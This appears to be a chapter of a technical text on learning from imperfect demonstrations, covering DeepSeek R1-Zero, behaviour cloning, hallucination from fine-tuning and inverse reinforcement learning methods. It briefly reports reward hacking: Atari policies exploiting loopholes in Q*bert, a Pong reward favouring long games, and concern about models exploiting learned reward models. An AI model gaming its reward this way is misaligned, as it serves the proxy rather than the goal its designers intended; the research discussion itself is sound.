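In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to language models. It trained a model called R1-Zero to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic without first fine-tuning it on human reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that collecting human reasoning is slow and introduces people's cognitive biases. They added that a model trained to reproduce human steps cannot outperform its examples or find better methods that people don't use. In the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team also wrote that human solutions often leave out the steps where the writer checks the work or reconsiders. A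 model trained to copy such solutions gets no examples of those steps.

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the final answers. Each attempt's advantage was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. (This example omits a second reward, for using the required format.) Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely, without constraining the reasoning itself.

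On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, ending well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing.

To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained another model, R1, from the same base. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, and then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. The table gives percentage scores for R1-Zero and each stage of R1.

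| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The first fine-tuning alone took the model to 59.0 on the AIME, far above R1-Zero's starting point, so cloning a few thousand examples taught it a lot. The fine-tuned model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much weaker at mathematics, and even the final model did not match R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning after the first fine-tuning to the small number of examples, but a ceiling set by human-style reasoning would produce the same pattern. DeepSeek also rewarded R1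 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance but made its reasoning easier to read. People valued that readability, which a reward for correct answers did not encourage.

R1-Zero relied more on human examples than AlphaGo Zero did. Its base model had already learned from web pages and books containing a great deal of human mathematics and code, and the team credits this material for the plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from. Reinforcement learning also needed answers that a program could check. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek went back to examples made with human annotators and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, to give the model less chance to exploit a learned reward model.

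### Copies that beat the people they copy

A cloned model can sometimes outperform every person in its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Three separate models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

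The first two models both reached ratings of around 1500, but only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its choices. At temperature $\tau$, a model picks move $a$ with probability proportional to $p(a)^{1/\tau}$, where $p(a)$ is the probability it learned. At $\tau = 1$, it plays each move about as often as the people it learned from, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest $p(a)$.

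At temperature 1, a perfect clone of $k$ players has the policy

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of player $i$. For any given set of positions, its average reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best player. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as a majority vote. Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move. Forty of them find it, and the other 60 make ten different mistakes, six players to each. A clone at temperature 1 plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, while a clone that always plays the most common move gets it right every time.

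Now suppose the 60 players all fall into the same trap. That mistake is then the most common move, so the clone at low temperature never plays the good move and does worse than both the clone at temperature 1 and the average player. The same would happen if 30 of 100 doctors wrote A and the other 70, who had never learned about the warning signs, wrote B. A clone at temperature 1 would score 2.3 on average, while one that always chose the most common answer would score 2.

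The proofs by Zhang and colleagues cover cases in which the mistakes are random. In one, a single expert is usually right but sometimes picks an answer at random. In another, each expert is reliable in one area and guesses everywhere else, so the mistakes cancel out. The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions, as would happen if weaker players mostly played sensibly but occasionally made serious blunders that differed from player to player.

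The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In common positions, the moves in the games of players rated up to 1500 were less varied. This is only indirect evidence that the better players' errors overlapped more, since less variety could also mean that more of them had found the best move. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

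### Answers the expert knows and the model does not

Cloning also causes trouble when the expert knows more than the model, a problem OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described in a talk that The Decoder reported. A language model learns most of its facts from the huge body of text it trains on first. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples and, in Schulman's account, mainly teaches the model what to do with facts it already has. If the model already associates Star Wars with science fiction, cloning the answer "Sci-Fi" to a question about the film's genre teaches it to report what it knows.

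Suppose another training question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model's first body of training text didn't include the answer, "Solo". Cloning the correct answer then teaches the model to make up answers when it hasn't learned the right one, even though what the annotator wrote is true. Annotators usually can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

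For example, suppose an expert writes confident, correct answers to 100 questions, and the model can already answer 60 of them correctly. Cloning then trains the model to recall an answer in 60 cases and to guess in the other 40. Given 100 new questions of the same kind, it will answer all of them with equal confidence. If one guess in ten is right, 64 of its answers will be correct and 36 will be false.

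Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing, provided that the rewards distinguish a false answer from no answer. Let a correct answer earn +1, a false one −2 and "I don't know" 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than two thirds. The cloned model scores $64 - 72 = -8$ on the new questions, while a model that answered only the 60 it could get right and declined the rest would score 60. If false answers carry no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. R1-Zero's accuracy reward had this weakness because it gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

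Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, proposed rewards of this general form but noted that a model that never writes "I don't know" cannot earn a reward for writing it. Developers may have to train the model to imitate some examples of the phrase first, and it may then use the phrase too often. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly proposed using cloning to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He also warned that a comparison between two answers does not show how much worse the false one is.

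The same problem arises when a small model is trained to copy a larger model's answers. The larger model has more facts, so the smaller one learns to sound better informed than it is. Goldberg points out that a model can also learn to decline questions it could have answered, if the model it copies could not answer them.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that the results of Ouyang and colleagues contradict the argument, because their model invented facts less often when trained only on demonstrations than when it also had reinforcement learning. But that comparison used tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a text in the prompt. Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model must answer from memory, so the results are weak evidence against it. The second objection was that fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the model may simply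 learn the new fact.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share of answers that were new to it. The model did eventually learn the new facts, as the objection predicts, but much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, it also gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping the training early prevented most of this increase, because the model had learned few of the new facts by then.

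Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a model's answer to an unfamiliar question tends to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those answers were confident, the model answers confidently too. When the researchers replaced them with "I don't know", the model became more likely to say that it did not know. In the example of 100 questions, the training answers for the 40 that the model cannot answer would therefore largely determine how it responds to other unfamiliar questions. Developers must test the model to identify those 40 before they can relabel them.

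### Information that only the expert can see

The expert may also have information about a particular case that the learner lacks. Suppose the doctor is prescribing a drug, and patients with weak kidneys need a smaller dose. She has already seen each patient's kidney test result, so she never asks about their kidneys, and the result does not appear in the conversation used for training. Of 100 patients, 90 have normal kidneys and get the standard dose, and 10 have weak kidneys and get the smaller one.

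If $h$ is the hidden result, a perfect clone of her behaviour has the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, h)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the doctor's policy and $P(h \mid s)$ is the probability of each result given the visible conversation. Following this policy amounts to guessing the result and then acting as if the guess were a fact. The clone gives the standard dose 90 per cent of the time, whoever the patient is, so on average 9 of the 10 patients with weak kidneys get too much. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, since the clone would then give all 10 the standard dose.

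The clone also copies the expert's habit of not asking for information, even though it lacks some of what she knew. Its overconfidence is hard to notice because each reply reads like one of hers. Developers could try to put everything she knows into the training data, but experts use so much unstated information that they would probably miss something, and the clone's output wouldn't reveal what was missing.

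A clone can be underconfident for the opposite reason. If a model could infer the kidney result from details a less experienced doctor had overlooked, it would still ask that doctor's questions and then recommend the dose the doctor would have chosen. This is usually less dangerous, but it wastes time and makes the model look less capable than it is. The same mismatch can occur when the model and the person it copies have the same information. People use a calculator when they can't easily do the arithmetic in their heads, and a clone will use one just as often, whether its own arithmetic is better or worse than theirs.

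Reinforcement learning pushes a system to correct both errors, because the system gets more reward if it asks only when the answer would help. The penalty for drift in RLHF works against this correction, because it penalizes an improvement in calibration as much as any other change that alters the model's probabilities by the same amount.

In a longer conversation, the clone's first guess can also lead it to a false conclusion. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem. In the training data, every standard dose follows a normal test result, so a standard dose there is conclusive evidence that the patient's kidneys are normal. When the clone writes the standard dose without seeing a test result, the chance that the patient's kidneys are normal is still 90 per cent. But a model trained to continue text treats its own words as though the doctor had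 written them, so it may go on to tell the patient that the kidney test was fine.

In causal notation, the clone uses $P(h \mid a)$, the probability of the result after seeing an informed expert choose $a$. It should use $P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$, the probability after someone has set the action to $a$, which here equals $P(h)$. Ortega and colleagues showed that training can teach the second kind of inference if the expert supplies the correct action at each step while the learner acts. Recordings of the expert working alone do not provide this signal.

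### Learning from correct answers without copying them

Even an expert with no gaps in skill or knowledge has habits of wording that a learner doesn't need to copy. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn from such an expert when a question has many correct answers and the learner needs to give only one. In the simplest version, a reward function $r^*(x, y)$ is 1 if $y$ is a fully correct answer to question $x$ and 0 otherwise. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question, and its goal is to answer new questions nearly as well as the expert.

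The usual theory of cloning assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known, limited set $\Pi$. The learner picks the policy in $\Pi$ that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, a method called maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the cloning loss. If the expert always answers correctly, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner's share of wrong answers is at most

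$$\frac{6 \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1 per cent.

However, the assumption requires modeling everything the expert might do, including how they choose between equally good wordings. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward function belongs to a known, limited set $\mathcal{R}$, and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way. They prove that maximum likelihood can then fail completely, even though every demonstration is correct.

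Suppose that a question has 20 possible answers and that $\mathcal{R}$ contains two reward functions. Under the true function 11 answers are correct, under the false one 10 are, and only one answer is correct under both. The expert always gives that answer. A natural way to apply maximum likelihood is to assume that the expert picks at random from the correct answers. The expert's answer then has probability 1/11 under the true function and 1/10 under the false one, so the learner chooses the false function. It then picks at random from the 10 answers that are correct under that function, and is right one time in ten. More demonstrations would only add to the evidence for the false function. A learner that repeated the expert's answer would always be right.

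Maximum likelihood can still permit a bad policy if we drop the assumption about how the expert chooses. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the true reward function only 0 is correct, while under the other function both are. Every demonstration is 0, which fits both functions. A policy that answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question gives the demonstrations the highest possible probability, so maximum likelihood cannot rule it out. This proof shows only that the method permits such a policy. A real network would probably answer 0 to new questions too because of how networks generalise, but the cloning loss does not require it to.

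Joshi and colleagues' own method keeps a weight for each reward function in $\mathcal{R}$, starting at 1. For each question, it takes these steps:

1. It gives the answer with the largest total weight behind it, counting every function under which that answer is correct.
2. It sees the expert's answer, without finding out whether its own was right.
3. It sets the weight of a function to zero if the expert's answer is wrong under that function.
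4. It doubles the weight of a function if the expert's answer is right under it but the learner's own answer is wrong.

The total weight never grows. The functions that support only the expert's answer double in weight, while those that support only the learner's answer drop to zero. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so the first group started with no more weight than the second, and the doubling adds no more than the zeroing removes. The true function's weight never drops to zero and doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$. This cannot exceed the starting total $|\mathcal{R}|$, so $M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$. With a million candidate functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Without the doubling, the number of mistakes could grow in proportion to the number of functions.

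The method has not replaced cloning in practice. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every possible reward function, and the number of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to apply the method to language models.

It would not remove the limit set by the doctor's ability either. If her usual reply B counts as fully correct, the true reward function, which ranks A higher, loses all its weight at the first demonstration. Joshi and colleagues' version for imperfect experts lowers weights gradually, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the expert. Suppose the rewards are rescaled so that A is worth 1 and B two thirds, and the method uses its largest step size for imperfect experts. Each time the doctor and the learner both answer B, the true function loses about 9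 per cent of its weight, while a function that ranks B highest loses nothing.

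## Inferring goals from demonstrators who fall short

Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle do better than the expert it learns from. Unlike a system that only copies the expert's behaviour, one that has inferred the expert's goal can search for better ways to achieve it. Inferring the goal from behaviour is difficult because the standard method gives high reward to whatever people do often.

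### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed this method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They describe each route $\zeta$ by a list of features $f(\zeta)$, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assume its reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w^\top f(\zeta)$. The learner has to find the weights $w$.

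Many sets of weights fit the same driving. If every weight is zero, for example, all routes are equally good and any driving is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore require the learner's routes to have the same average features as the drivers' routes, and among all the probability distributions that meet this condition they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least about anything else. That distribution is

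$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top f(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp(w^\top f(\zeta'))}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with a rationality parameter of 1, applied to whole routes. The learner fits the weights as follows:

1. It averages the features over all the demonstrations, which gives $\tilde{f}$.
2. It starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how probable they make each route, and so which average features to expect.
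3. It raises the weight of every feature that the drivers show more often than expected, and lowers the weight of every feature they show less often.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the expected features match the observed ones.

The size of each adjustment is proportional to the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid w)\, f(\zeta)$$

This formula uses only the learner's own expectations and the frequencies in the demonstrations. Suppose that the doctor's usual reply, B, gives advice, the better answer, A, gives the same advice and adds the questions about the leg and breathlessness, and C does neither. The two features are advice and questions. With both weights at zero, the learner expects each answer a third of the time, so it expects advice in 67 per cent of replies and questions in 33 per cent. The doctor gives advice in 88 per cent and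 never asks the questions, so the first adjustment is +0.21 for advice and −0.33 for questions. The weight for advice settles at its true value of 2, but the weight for questions keeps falling because no finite weight makes A's probability zero.

Ziebart and colleagues point out that once the features match, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, but no better, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. This limit did not matter for predicting taxi routes. On 7,403 test trips, the route to which the model gave the highest probability shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for a model based on the assumption that drivers take the fastest route.

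Scoring whole routes also avoids an error that a learner makes when it applies the Boltzmann rule separately at each junction. Suppose there are three equally good routes, and two of them begin with the same turning. This method predicts that half the drivers will take the route that starts differently and a quarter will take each of the others. If a third of the drivers actually take each route, the learner will wrongly infer that they dislike the route that starts differently.

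### Random errors and systematic limits

A learner can outperform the demonstrator by planning to maximise the total inferred reward. This works when the demonstrator's errors are random. Suppose the doctor has a colleague who knows about the questions but is careless, with a rationality parameter of 0.5. The colleague writes A 55 per cent of the time, B 33 per cent and C 12 per cent, for an average value of 2.3. A learner that wrongly assumes a parameter of 1 will infer rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0. The differences are half their true size, but the order is right, so a system that maximises these rewards will always write A.

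*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same general point, that a wrong assumption about the expert's level of randomness only rescales the inferred reward. The scale matters if a training method weighs the reward against something else. In RLHF, for example, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drift. A learner can also estimate the rationality parameter together with the reward, given prior beliefs about both. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) did this and obtained policies significantly better than the demonstrator's, judged by the demonstrator's own preferences.

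If the learner assumes that the doctor could write A, no value of the parameter explains why she never does, as the earlier calculation showed. The 2026 analysis also covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective. The learner then has the same shortfall as the expert, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

### Ranking the demonstrations

One way to get past the ceiling is to tell the learner which demonstrations are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, called their version T-REX. Its input is a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and it fits a reward function $\hat{r}$ to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model:

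$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat{r}(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat{r}(s)\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that demonstration $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$, and each sum runs over the situations in one demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on $\hat{r}$. The method assumes that the ranking is roughly right and that the features that distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones also distinguish excellent ones from good ones. If a few of the doctor's replies contained one question about warning signs and she ranked those highest, the learner could extrapolate to a reply with several. If none did, the learner could tell from the ranking only that B is better than C.

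A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), removed the need for human ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains a clone to imitate the demonstrator. It then adds noise by making the clone act at random some fraction of the time, and ranks recordings with less noise higher. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more noise makes performance worse.

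Both groups tested their methods on Atari video games, with demonstrations from partly trained programs. The T-REX experiments used the true game scores to rank 12 recordings of each game. The two methods had different demonstrations, so the table compares each method with the best demonstration in its own set. Each result is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
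|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. The Q\*bert scores are weak evidence that either method inferred the goal, because the T-REX policy used a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge that appeared in no demonstration, and the D-REX policy used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games over winning ones.

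Results with people were more mixed. When T-REX learned from novices' demonstrations ranked by true score, it beat the best novice in three of five games. In another test, six online workers watched each pair of the programs' recordings and chose the better one. Their most common choice agreed with the true scores in only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

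T-REX fits a reward model to rankings, which are judgements of quality, just as RLHF does. The demonstrations mainly provide the material to judge. The results therefore show that a person who plays badly can still teach a system to play well if somebody can tell which of the games went better, but not that a learner can recover the goal from bad play alone.

D-REX seems to do that, but it replaces the judge with an assumption that performance falls steadily as noise is added. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex domains. Even where it does, the inferred reward can be wrong. Suppose that adding noise to a clone of the doctor means choosing at random among A, B and C. The clone's answers have an average value of 1.76 and random answers average 1.67, so noise does make the answers worse. But the questions about the leg appear in a third of the random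 answers and in none of the clone's. D-REX treats features that become more common with noise as probably bad, so it would infer that asking the questions is a mistake.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. If $J^*$ is the best possible return and $J_D$ the demonstrator's average return, it is enough that

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

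where $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward error of at most 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short by more than 2 in total. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, provided that the learned reward is accurate. Rankings help with the accuracy. If each comparison were a random cut through the possible weights, seven would be enough to remove 99 per cent of the ambiguity, although real comparisons are not random cuts.

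A learner can also outperform the demonstrator with less information than a full ranking. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Syed and Schapire that knowing which features are good and which are bad can be enough. In the doctor's case, one remark that questions about warning signs are good would help the learner more than any number of her replies.

### Estimating each demonstrator's errors

When several people give demonstrations, a learner can also compare them with one another. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone pursues the same goal but that each person misjudges it in their own way. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator $i$ the policy

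$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{w + b_i}(s, a)\big)$$

The weights $w$ describe the shared reward, $b_i$ is the person's bias, $\beta_i$ is how reliably they act on what they believe, and $Q_{w+b_i}$ is the action value under their biased version of the reward. The data must identify who gave each demonstration, but not which demonstrators are good. The learner adjusts each $b_i$ to match that person's behaviour, and adjusts $w$ to match an average of everybody's behaviour, weighted towards more reliable people.

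Beliaev and Pedarsani show that standard IRL, which lacks the separate terms, performs only as well as the average member of a mixed group of demonstrators. In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED improved on maximum-entropy IRL by 30 per cent on average. In a simulated moon landing with three unreliable and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, while a comparable method without the separate terms reached 0.68 times.

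However, the simulated biases in the grid world were drawn at random with an average of zero, so they tended to cancel out. If the question about the leg is worth 1 and three doctors treat it as worth 0, 1 and 2, their average is right. But if none of the three ever learned to ask it, all of them will behave as though it were worth, say, −5. IRLEED penalises large biases, because otherwise it could set the shared reward to zero and attribute everyone's behaviour to bias. The explanation with the smallest penalty is therefore a shared reward of −5 and no bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that several combinations of reward and bias fit the data equally well and that they cannot guarantee finding the true reward.

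### Models of particular biases

Psychologists have described many ways in which people depart from rational choice, and researchers can build these into a learner's model of a person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did so for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Their learner computes what a person with each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases would do, then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations that fit the observed choices.

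Evans and colleagues model inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward $t$ days away by $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k = 1$, and a person can have a reward of 6 in four days or 10 in five. Today these feel like 1.2 and 1.7, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. Four days later they feel like 6 and 5, and the person takes the smaller one. A learner that assumes a constant discount rate can explain the change of mind only as noise, whereas one that allows for hyperbolic discounting can infer that the person wanted the larger reward and gave in to temptation. Human subjects who were shown the same choices also explained them by systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

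This approach requires someone to know which biases to include. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to limits of attention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that earlier models of human error generally treat a person's policy as fixed, which is wrong for a doctor who is still learning.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. To separate the planner from the reward function, they had to assume either that the learner already knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In tests with simulated biased demonstrators, learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural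 network is only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

### When the model of the person is wrong

These models are all at best roughly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in one affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate, cited earlier, prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of how actions affect the world can lead to a very wrong reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also show that tiny biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the worst case. They are somewhat more optimistic, though, because they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error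 in the human model.

Rare actions illustrate the worst cases, because the Boltzmann model turns ratios of frequencies into differences in reward. Suppose one doctor writes A once in 100 replies and another writes it once in 10,000. Their behaviour differs in fewer than one reply in 100, but the inferred reward for A differs by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which is more than the gap between the best and worst answers. Limited skill produces this kind of data, since people rarely or never take actions they cannot manage.

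Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior. They also found that a learner with the correct model can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. In one example, a person stands near a hole, with a different reward on each side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the learner learns nothing about them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one is larger.

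Decisions under uncertainty can be informative for a similar reason. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) studied people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and proved that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever the chance of a blood clot seems high enough. If all her patients have either a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance, her decisions fit almost any view of how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. If she scans a patient with a 12 per cent chance but not one with an 8 per cent chance, she must consider a missed clot between about 7 and 12 times as bad. The result extends to people who do not decide optimally.

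In both cases, the person's behaviour depends on the reward, even if irrationally, but a plain inability can remove that dependence. The doctor who has never thought of asking about the leg would write the same replies whether A was worth 3 or 300, so we could not infer A's value from them even with a perfect model of her limits.

### Limiting the regret instead of modelling the error

A learner can also assume a limit on how much people lose through their mistakes without assuming how they make them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) studied one optimal expert and several weaker ones whose maximum regret the learner knows, such as a professional racing driver alongside test drivers and newcomers. The weaker experts help the learner only if they behave differently from the best one. For example, if a test driver chooses a different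 action and loses at most 0.1 by it, the two actions differ in value by at most 0.1.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for an optimal expert. They describe each demonstrator's behaviour by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, which is the share of the time, with later steps counting for less, that the person spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The average reward of this behaviour is $r^\top d$, the reward of each situation and action multiplied by its share and added up. Its regret under the reward function $r$ is

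$$\text{Regret}(r, d) = \max_{d'} r^\top d' - r^\top d$$

where $d'$ ranges over all possible behaviour. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues consider only reward functions whose values are non-negative and add up to 1. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared amount $\epsilon_k$, the most regret that the person could have. The learner keeps the reward functions that are consistent with all $K$ demonstrators:

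$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \{\, r : \text{Regret}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \,\}$$

This is called the feasible reward set. Adding demonstrators can only shrink it, and the true reward function stays in it as long as no declared amount is too low.

Suppose half of all consultations concern swelling and half concern doses, and each kind has one right reply, worth 0.5, and one wrong reply, worth nothing. One doctor always gets swelling right and doses wrong, and her colleague does the reverse. A perfect doctor would average 0.5 and each of these two averages 0.25, so both fall short by 0.25, which is their declared amount. Suppose another reward function gives the right reply about doses a value of 1 and every other reply nothing. The perfect doctor would still average 0.5, but the doctor who gets doses wrong would average 0. Her regret would be 0.5, twice the declared amount,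 so the learner can discard this reward function.

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how well the set recovers the true goal. Both limit the regret that ideal behaviour $d^*$ can have under any reward function left in the set. If this regret is zero, every remaining reward function makes the ideal behaviour optimal. One theorem covers the case where somebody is nearly ideal:

$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \text{Regret}(r, d^*) \le \min_{(d, \epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\}$$

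The minimum runs over the demonstrators and all weighted averages of them, and $\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancies. In the example, a third doctor who gives the right reply 99 times in 100 to both kinds of patient has a distance of 0.02 and a regret of 0.005, so the limit is 0.025.

The other theorem needs no good demonstrator, only enough variety among bad ones. It relies on the fact that

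$$\text{Regret}(r, d_k) = \text{Regret}(r, d^*) + r^\top (d^* - d_k)$$

A demonstrator's regret is the regret of ideal behaviour plus the amount by which she trails it. Suppose her declared amount only just covers how far she trails ideal behaviour when ideal behaviour is optimal. Her regret will exceed that amount under any false reward function that leaves her at least as far behind and also makes ideal behaviour suboptimal. If every seriously false reward function does this to at least one demonstrator, the set contains only reward functions that are nearly right.

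The two doctors in the example do not meet this condition. A reward function that swaps right and wrong for both kinds of consultation also gives each doctor a regret of exactly 0.25, so it stays in the set. Kim and colleagues therefore add a step in which the learner picks the reward function in the set that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. With a baseline that gets everything wrong, this step puts all the reward on the two right replies, and the declared amounts then force an equal split between them. This recovers the true reward function, but the learner relies on the baseline to identify which replies are wrong.

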